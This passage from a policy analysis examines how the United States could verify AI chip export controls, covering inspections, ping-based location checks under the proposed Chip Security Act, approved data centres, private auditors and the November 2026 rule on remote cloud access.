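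The Super Micro case shows how much a single discovery can change the minimum. If all of Company-1's servers went to China, their 40,000 to 67,000 chips would make up 9% to 15% of the 450,000. The public didn't know about these servers until the indictment. Inspections could narrow the range if BIS chose some sites at random and used a test that works, because it could then estimate the share of chips missing from declared sites. Checks aimed at suspicious buyers are better for catching violators, but they can't produce this estimate because those buyers aren't a representative sample.

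### The case for inspections

BIS visits can be useful even if a hair dryer can defeat them, because smugglers have to spend effort on defeating them. The group allegedly had to get thousands of replicas, rent warehouses, forge leases and bring more people into the secret. The expense was trivial, since even at $1,000 each, 5,000 replicas would cost $5 million, or 0.2% of what Company-1 spent on servers. The risk of exposure was probably a bigger burden, because any extra helper might talk and investigators might find any forged document.

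Preparing fake servers for an inspection also creates evidence. A trader who ships servers to the wrong country can claim not to have known where they were going, but that claim is much harder to make after a camera has filmed the trader moving serial numbers onto dummy servers. The defendants faced a separate charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, and one has now admitted guilt.

Visits can also produce leads. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS finds suspected diversion by combining end-use checks with trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' voluntary self-disclosures. Feldgoise thinks the realistic aim is to break up large smuggling rings rather than to stop every smuggled chip. A single unfavourable check on a reseller could lead to all its other customers, but only if someone opens an investigation. The inspector general found that this did not always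 happen.

It is less clear that additional money is best spent on visits. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with checks that time a chip's signals. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. The researchers would still keep inspectors to investigate in person when a chip stops responding or responds from the wrong place.

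## Checking where a chip is by signal delay: the Chip Security Act

A server can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a short message, called a ping, and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. This method is called ping-based or delay-based location verification. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would let the Commerce Department require pings or one of several alternatives for exported AI chips.

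The method needs no inspector on site, and dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case could not respond to the signal. It would also fill a large gap in what officials know. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

### How the timing works

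A ping relies on the same secret key in the chip as an inspector's laptop test, but works over a network:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

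Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 15 milliseconds:

200 × 15 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The chip is therefore within 1,500 km of Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in mainland China.

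The result is the chip's maximum distance from the landmark, not its position. Erich Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". The chip may be much closer than the limit, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. If signing always takes at least 5 of the 15 milliseconds, the landmark can subtract those 5 milliseconds and lower the limit to 1,000 km. Otherwise it has to count them as travel time.

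A slow reply proves little about a chip's location. A chip in the next building might take 40 milliseconds to reply over a congested network, and a delay that long is consistent with any location within 4,000 km. Slow results in laboratory speed tests also prove little.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond also assumes ordinary fibre. A cautious verifier could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. A chip that replied in 15 milliseconds could then be up to 2,250 km away, far enough to be in Hainan. The reply would have to reach the landmark within about 13 milliseconds to rule the island out.

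### Why the servers have to be close

Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so even a straight cable would give a round trip of 14 milliseconds. If the actual round trip is 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km of the landmark in Singapore, a range that includes both Bangkok and parts of southern China. A reply to a landmark in Bangkok within a few milliseconds would show that the chip is in or near Bangkok. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

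The method is harder to use near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so to show that a chip is not in China, a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign. Over longer distances the method has plenty of room for error. AI Frontiers mentions a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Moscow is about 5,000 km from Mumbai, so a chip in Moscow would take at least 50 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Mumbai.

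GPS is far more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, concluded that signal timing is harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls. The lower precision also benefits the owner, because a ping doesn't reveal the chip's exact address. The ping doesn't reveal the data the chip is processing either.

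Engineers have built a basic version of this location check for NVIDIA's H100, but there is no public record of a large trial against people trying to defeat it.

### What a ping misses

A chip can respond to a ping only when it is switched on and connected to a network, so pings can't track chips in a lorry, a container or a warehouse, where smugglers often divert them. The buyer in the Super Micro case was supposedly keeping its servers in storage, and it could have used the same explanation if they hadn't responded to pings. To catch this, a verifier would need to set a date by which each chip must start responding.

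Physical trackers can follow chips for part of their journey. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they thought likely to be diverted. This can work for selected shipments, but a smuggler who finds the device can remove it.

Chips may also stop responding because they break or their owners turn them off for maintenance. Suppose a million chips have been exported, 1% are offline on a given day for these reasons, and smugglers have diverted 0.1%. About 10,000 of the silent chips would not have been diverted and 1,000 would have been, so only one alarm in 11 would point to a diverted chip. Waiting a few weeks would help, since most of the chips that weren't diverted would be back online. Looking for whole racks or buildings that went silent together would also help.

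The landmarks need trustworthy operators, because anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. The chip's key also has to stay secret, but someone with physical access might be able to extract it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

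Avellar and Grunewald accept that a capable smuggler could evade pings, but still think the method is worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive. Ansari similarly argues that since nobody can make hardware checks tamper-proof, they should aim to leave evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does. This seems a reasonable standard for profit-seeking smugglers, but a government that badly wants the chips may be willing to pay far more.

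Finally, a chip's location does not show how it is being used. A chip in southern Malaysia can pass hourly checks from a landmark in Singapore while a customer in China rents it to design weapons. Pings also help little with the H200s that BIS has licensed for China. At best they could confirm the city, but the approved buyer and a military institute might be a few kilometres apart, and the landmark would have to be in China.

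### A register of where chips should be

A ping shows roughly where a chip is. To know whether that location is a violation, officials also need to know where the chip should be, and there is currently no central register of this.

The simplest way to create one would be for companies to report each sale. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS require a notification whenever anyone exports or re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. Avellar and Grunewald want a register of serial numbers and owners, which would also let officials spot inconsistencies between companies' reports. They warn that covering re-exports would take cooperation from foreign companies and governments, some of which may refuse.

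NVIDIA already keeps records of its chips' cryptographic identities, so the register could begin with every chip that leaves the factory, including any that are later smuggled. The locations would be less reliable, because they come from the companies that buy and resell the chips.

Somebody also has to notice when a chip is in the wrong place. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen (September 2026), recommends giving this job to a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. That body would remain responsible for a chip however many times it changes owners, because if the duty passed to each new owner, smugglers would be responsible for reporting themselves.

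### Comparing the methods

CSET's researchers judged methods by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They looked at five families of methods:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, in which owners send chips to be checked
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

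Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

Avellar and Grunewald agree about those two methods but not about mail-in inspection. Their random return requests are a type of mail-in inspection in which owners send chips to an American embassy at short notice.

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating for effectiveness | Meets all of CSET's criteria? |
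|---|---|---|
| Pings | High | Yes |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes |
| Random return requests or other mail-in inspection | High | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |
| GPS or network-based estimates | Not rated | No |
| Inventory management tools | Not rated | No |

CSET's doubts about security are understandable. Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that an owner could send a replica or put the right serial number on a different chip, and that embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. They suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and requiring owners to use an established courier so they can't easily post a chip from somewhere else. BIS could also lend owners replacement chips while it examines the originals.

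A cryptographic test would expose most replicas, but it is awkward to do at an embassy. The H200s in eight-chip servers can't run on their own, so staff would need a compatible server to plug them into. But return requests, unlike pings, work on chips that are switched off. An owner who claims that 5,000 servers are still in boxes can't answer a ping, but should be able to produce a few of the chips.

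### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The earlier IAPS study estimated that setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. The higher figures are safer for planning, and they are still small compared with the price of the chips. Across a million chips, running the landmarks would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while an H200 costs about $27,000.

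Visiting 88 large data centres twice a year might cost a similar amount, based on the earlier guess of $4.4 million. But landmarks could check every working chip daily, including those in small data centres that inspectors would rarely reach.

CSET's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios also favor pings, which were at least as cost-effective as inspections in every scenario. Their advantage grows as companies deploy more chips. These results depend on assumptions about how smugglers behave and how well each method works, which nobody has been able to measure in the field. The simulations also compare the two methods only with each other, so pings could be more cost-effective than inspections and still miss most smuggling.

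CSET expects checking a chip's location by signal delay to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and some real benefits, mainly leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. But it says the method's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that no one can know how much smuggling the method would deter.

The researchers would first let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, then have BIS decide after a test period whether to mandate one. They also want a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks and reporting servers. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers set up the landmarks. That might be quicker, but manufacturers would then be checking on their own customers and could lose sales over a bad result.

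### What the Act would require

In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed adding the Chip Security Act to the House's annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

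The options for checking a chip's location are pings, periodic on-site audits, and periodic statements from a trusted company, such as an American cloud provider, that all its chips are accounted for. An American company could make these statements only if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the Act could take full effect without anyone using signal delay to check a chip's location.

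The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips to supply the information. This would be the central register that CSET and IAPS want. The text permits but doesn't require this register, or a rule that companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

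Before writing the rules, the department would have to consult industry and outside experts and report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms it favours. Proposed rules would follow within 270 days. Within two years it would also have to assess whether stronger mechanisms were needed, and it would then have up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, companies might not have to adopt the stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030.

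Rehman (2026), a critic with no legal background, calls these deadlines far too long in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman also notes that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. Both criticisms seem fair, although the deadlines are maximums and the department could make audits random.

The main duty also weakened between March and June. The March version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires them only to the extent that they are consistent with the department's recommendations to Congress, so the department could limit the requirement by recommending little.

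*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates that the March version of the bill would require 10 more BIS staff at an average of $240,000 each per year, for a total of $12 million by 2031. This covers writing rules, handling licences and finding unlicensed exporters, but not the cost of the mechanisms to industry. CBO expected very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

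### Progress through Congress

The Senate version of the Act, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Neither chamber later passed the Act as a separate bill.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December to include it and two other chip bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of those two would block sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

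The final text of the defence bill came out on 8 December and would require businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate would also have to pass the bill and the President sign it. The details of the tracking requirements may have changed since June.

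### NVIDIA's own software

NVIDIA has been developing location software that works on the same principle, timing replies to servers that NVIDIA runs. The software is part of a service for managing fleets of chips and will reportedly be available first on Blackwell. Because customers choose whether to install it, it can help an honest owner prove where its chips are, but a smuggler can leave it out.

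NVIDIA has not endorsed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In private NVIDIA seems to have been more confident that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said the company's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

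NVIDIA's own software and the H100 prototype make it hard to argue that checking a chip's location by ping is infeasible. A better objection is that the method is untested against smugglers, since a system that works for willing customers may work much less well against them.

### The dispute over hidden controls

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that NVIDIA had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

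NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later it publicly opposed backdoors, spyware and kill switches, which let an outsider disable a chip. It argued that building in backdoors or kill switches would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

Supporters of the Act answer that it requires none of these. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from a research and advocacy group, goes further and says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The June text says only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that restricts where a chip will work, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This wording does not forbid the department from requiring them.

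A chip can answer a ping without having a kill switch. It only has to sign a number, which gives the landmark no power to stop the chip. But a buyer still has to trust that the firmware, which NVIDIA writes and signs, does nothing else. When NVIDIA announced its location software, it said it planned to publish the code of the program that customers install. Outsiders could then check that program, but not the proprietary firmware underneath.

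Beijing also objected on economic grounds when lawmakers moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, calling them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). NVIDIA worries that foreign customers who suspect hidden controls will buy from someone else. The June text partly allows for this by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without such requirements. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

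## Approved data centres and paid private auditors

A government can also approve a data centre before any chips go into it. The operator agrees to admit inspectors and report what is inside, and in return it can buy chips without a licence for each sale. BIS set up a programme like this in October 2024. A more recent proposal would have private companies do most of the inspecting.

### The 2024 programme

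Since 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved trusted companies in China and India as "validated end users", which could receive certain American goods without individual licences. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) added a version for data centres. Operators could apply from any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5.

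An applicant had to list its current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. It also had to describe its physical security, network, staff vetting and cybersecurity, and how much computing each end use would need. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State judged the application and considered whether the host government had given assurances that the chips would be safe and secure. The applicant could not give these assurances itself, so the host government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments.

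Approval came with conditions that depended on the risk. BIS might require the operator to keep out anyone working for a company on the Entity List, for example, or limit how much computing it provided to countries of concern. The operator had to allow on-site reviews by American officials and send BIS a report every January and July. The report could cover:

- the controlled chips and other items in its inventory
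- when each delivery arrived and who received it
- how the data centre was using its computing power
- its current customers and what they used

The inventory would have given inspectors a current list of what should be at each site, which they usually lack. Each approval covered specific data centres. An operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, so it could not explain missing servers by saying they were in some other building.

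However, the operator wrote the reports itself. BIS could review its records and visit, but the rule set no minimum number of visits. A false report, especially one about customers' use, might therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

BIS expected only ten applications. It publishes the names of validated end users, and no data centre appears to have become one. Operators had little time to apply under the original terms before the AI Diffusion Rule changed them in January 2025. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the rule split the programme into "universal" and "national" approvals and added baseline security obligations, some of which would not take effect for a year. BIS never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it.

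The rescission presumably ended the split, but the data-centre programme predates the AI Diffusion Rule and may still be in force. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described its inventory and reporting duties as current. If the 2024 terms on eligible countries apply, more operators could now use the programme, because BIS has extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

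However, BIS has become less keen on approving foreign companies in advance. In August 2025 it called the older version of the programme a "loophole" and announced that it was removing three chip factories in China owned by Samsung and SK hynix (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It objected that foreign manufacturers could get American equipment without licences, not that they had diverted any.

### The Gulf deals

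The large chip sales to the Gulf have gone through licences instead. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati technology company G42 is building with American partners. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GB300 chips. It also let Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, buy the same amount.

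Both companies had to meet what the department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish them. They may be stricter than the terms of the 2024 programme. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether American inspectors are allowed to arrive unannounced or see a full list of customers.

G42 has also announced an "assurance compute framework" for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Avellar and Grunewald say the framework is still under development and aims to make the end use of computing more transparent. G42 has a conflict of interest because it earns money from the customers whose activity it would report. The framework would be more convincing if someone with no stake in G42's sales could examine the underlying logs.

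### Auditors for hire

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Aarne and Grunewald (2026) propose that BIS accredit private audit firms and approve each firm's plan for checking exported goods. Importers of certain products, such as AI chips, would have to hire one of these firms. The auditors would report suspected violations to BIS, which could penalise an audit firm that did not carry out its plan.

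The basic check would be a random visit in which the auditor counts the servers and inspects a few closely. Firms could also develop cheaper methods. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, and even manufacturers could apply for accreditation.

This would suit a small agency because importers would pay for the inspectors, whose number could grow with the number of chips. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could start the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. Companies' existing checks leave gaps. A 2025 article by the consultancy Secretariat, *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance*, cites a congressional subcommittee's finding that some large chipmakers did not audit their distributors every year, or at all.

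Aarne and Grunewald calculate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that larger sites get more visits. A simple example gives the same result. Suppose that the million chips are in 140 data centres of equal size. Six months of inspections make 420 visits, and if the auditors choose a site at random each time:

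chance of visiting a given site at least once = 1 − (1 − 1/140)^420 ≈ 95%

This result assumes that a single visit always reveals the diversion, and it depends heavily on the number of sites. With 1,400 data centres of about 700 chips each, the same 420 visits would have only a 26% chance of reaching any given site.

One estimate puts the cost of visits at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the purchase price. That is about $3,000 per visit, which seems low if two people have to fly in with test equipment. At $25,000 per visit, the cost would be $21 million a year, or $21 per chip, which is still less than 0.1% of the price of an H200.

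### Who pays the auditor

Under this proposal, the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An importer with something to hide will want a lenient auditor, and the auditor has a reason to be lenient because they will want to be hired again. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this kind of conflict of interest can distort audits.

Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory picked and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of a sample of 473 factories. They chose the half at random and left the other factories under the old system as a comparison. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

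- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within a limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

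The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the 80% figure doesn't show what any one of them would achieve alone.

Audits of suppliers to global brands show a similar pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and when they had audited the same factory before. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways of sourcing auditors at a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own employees recorded the most violations.

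Neither study was a randomised experiment, so differences between the factories could explain part of the results. Palmarozzo's finding also doesn't mean that chip manufacturers should audit their own customers, because a clothing brand checks factories it buys from, while a chip manufacturer would be checking companies it hopes to sell to again.

The table compares the Gujarat system with the January 2026 rule on laboratory tests for H200 chips and with Aarne and Grunewald's summary of their proposal.

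| Gujarat experiment | H200 laboratory rule | Export auditor proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the exporter chooses the lab | No, the importer chooses from accredited firms |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | No | No, the importer pays |
| Random rechecks by independent experts | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Higher pay for accurate results | No | No, but BIS can penalise a firm that does not carry out its plan |

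Neither scheme fully meets any of the four conditions. The laboratory rule bars a lab from owning part of any party to the sale, which removes some conflicts of interest, but the lab still has an interest in repeat business.

BIS could add the missing conditions to the auditor proposal fairly easily. It could collect a fixed fee from each importer, assign the auditor itself, and have its own officers recheck a random fifth of the visits. At 70 inspections a month, the officers would do 168 rechecks a year per million chips. If an audit firm filed five false reports, there would be a 67% chance that BIS rechecked at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5).

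These changes would help less against fraud of the kind alleged in the Super Micro case. Random assignment would make it harder for a buyer to arrange a "friendly" auditor. But if the auditor and the official who repeats the visit only read labels, replicas would fool them both. Rechecks would also have to follow quickly, because a smuggler can move servers between visits.

### Objections

Audit costs matter little for large data centres but could be a problem for small ones. A single eight-chip server costs roughly $400,000, so one $25,000 visit a year would cost about 6% of the server's price each year. Exempting small buyers would save them this expense, but smugglers could then avoid audits by splitting their orders among many small companies.

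Data-centre operators also have trade secrets to protect. A cloud company's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and the 2024 programme required this list along with a description of what each customer used. An accounting or testing firm may work for several of those competitors. If auditors checked only that the chips were present and working, they would see less confidential information but have almost no evidence of end use. Audits of rented computing would need even more of the provider's records.

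Foreign governments may see either scheme as infringing their sovereignty. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States seems to be moving towards a global licensing system, in which a country might need White House approval to build critical digital infrastructure or train its own frontier models. The host-government assurances in the 2024 programme fit this description fairly well, because they made a private company's purchase depend on talks between two governments.

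Private auditors might be more welcome than American officials, especially those from a Swiss company such as SGS or a German one such as TÜV. But governments can obstruct them too. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that five organisations, including Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD, would no longer carry out labour audits in Xinjiang, China, because official restrictions had made the work too difficult. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five employees. Accredited auditors therefore look much more practical in Malaysia or the Gulf than in China.

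It is also unclear who should be liable when an auditor misses a diversion. A clean audit would help an American seller argue that it had no "knowledge" of a reseller's diversion. This is reasonable if the audit was thorough, but a careless audit could protect the seller too. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), a critique of export-control audits, warns that uniform, scripted audits will do little to reduce diversion. It also notes that end-use certificates are essentially buyers' statements about themselves, so an auditor needs other evidence to check them.

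Under Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, BIS could penalise a firm for failing to carry out its audit plan. A firm that followed a weak plan might then avoid a penalty even if it missed an obvious fraud. But if auditors were liable for every missed diversion, they might refuse the riskiest clients, whose chips most need checking. Resale complicates liability further, since an auditor hired by the first importer may have no right to see the next owner's records.

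BIS could make audits a condition of a licence, and its staff would still review each buyer before the sale. If it instead waived the licence for importers that hired an auditor, it would lose that review, which produced the best results in the 1990s, and the first check on a buyer might come after the chips had arrived.

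## Rented computing power: the November 2026 rule on remote access

A company in Shanghai can use an NVIDIA chip in Malaysia without importing anything. It opens an account with a cloud provider, uploads its program and data, pays by the hour and downloads the results. An inspection or a ping would show that the chip is where it should be. This arrangement was usually legal, but since 19 November 2026 it can require a US licence if the customer rents enough computing power.

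### Why renting fell outside the controls

Export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Avellar and Grunewald cite a BIS policy statement of May 2025 that made an exception for some purposes. Under it, Americans who help train an AI model may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company based in a Country Group D:5 country. This exception depends on what the provider knows about the end use, so a provider that believed a false but plausible account of the customer's plans could carry on.

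The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed sold Chinese companies computing power from chips in South-East Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Commerce Department agents and Singapore law enforcement inspected the company on site in June 2025. The inspectors could look for missing chips, but renting out the chips that were still there was not in itself a violation.

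The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. BIS acted before the bill became law. Its rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will rent out too much of their computing power to certain customers, but doesn't redefine renting as an export.

### What the rule covers

A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual ratings. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it may allow some large rentals.

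The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean company rents 1,000 chips and sublets them to a company in Beijing, the data centre is still serving the Beijing company. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer across several of its own data centres if they are "linked". Morrison Foerster explains that this means they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

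The rule also covers changes of use after export. Suppose a data centre in Brazil buys 5,000 H200s for local customers, and two years later a Chinese company rents 1,000 of them. The owner or operator then needs a licence, although the chips have not moved. This applies even to an owner that took no part in the original export. A provider could also trigger the licence requirement within minutes by giving an existing customer more servers.

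Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

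American cloud companies have to observe the limit too, because their exclusion from the new country-based licences doesn't extend to remote access.

Finally, BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows each user.

### Where the line falls

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A customer can therefore rent up to 757 H200s without exceeding the limit. In eight-chip servers, that allows 94 full servers, or 752 chips. The 758 H200s needed to exceed the limit cost roughly $20 million, at about $27,000 per chip. Their servers draw a little under one megawatt at full load, a small fraction of the power a large data centre uses.

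Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are more powerful. NVIDIA's B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them reach the limit. A verifier therefore needs to know which chip model the customer is renting as well as how many.

The verifier also needs to know which customers' chips to add together. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each customer separately, one data centre could rent 700 H200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. If it applies to all of them together, the second customer would put the data centre over the limit.

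The limit applies to the capacity a customer rents, regardless of how much the customer uses it. A customer can run 757 H200s around the clock for a year without exceeding the limit, but renting 758 exceeds it even if they all sit idle.

### What 757 chips could train

The formula for total computing shows what a customer could do just below the line. An H200 has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation:

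989 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 757 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

A common rule of thumb converts this into a model size:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from the multiplications and additions each parameter needs for each token, first to make a prediction and then to correct it. With 2.3 × 10^24 operations, a company could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in 2023, also has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens.

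DeepSeek-V3 is a more useful comparison, because a Chinese company trained it and it was one of the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

At the same utilisation, a company could train a model of that class on 757 H200s in about 127 days without exceeding the threshold.

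Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Performing that many operations would take 757 H200s more than 50 years. The limit therefore seems well suited to obstructing frontier training runs, but it leaves ample computing power for training smaller models, running experiments and adapting models that others have trained.

The estimate depends heavily on utilisation, which outsiders rarely know. The 90-day total would be 1.2 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilisation and 2.9 × 10^24 at 50%. A customer that used 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double these figures, since the H200 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

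### The records a verifier would need

To apply the limit, a verifier has to establish who controls each customer and how many chips that customer had at any one time. The provider holds most of the evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Whether a customer has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Front companies and out-of-date registers |
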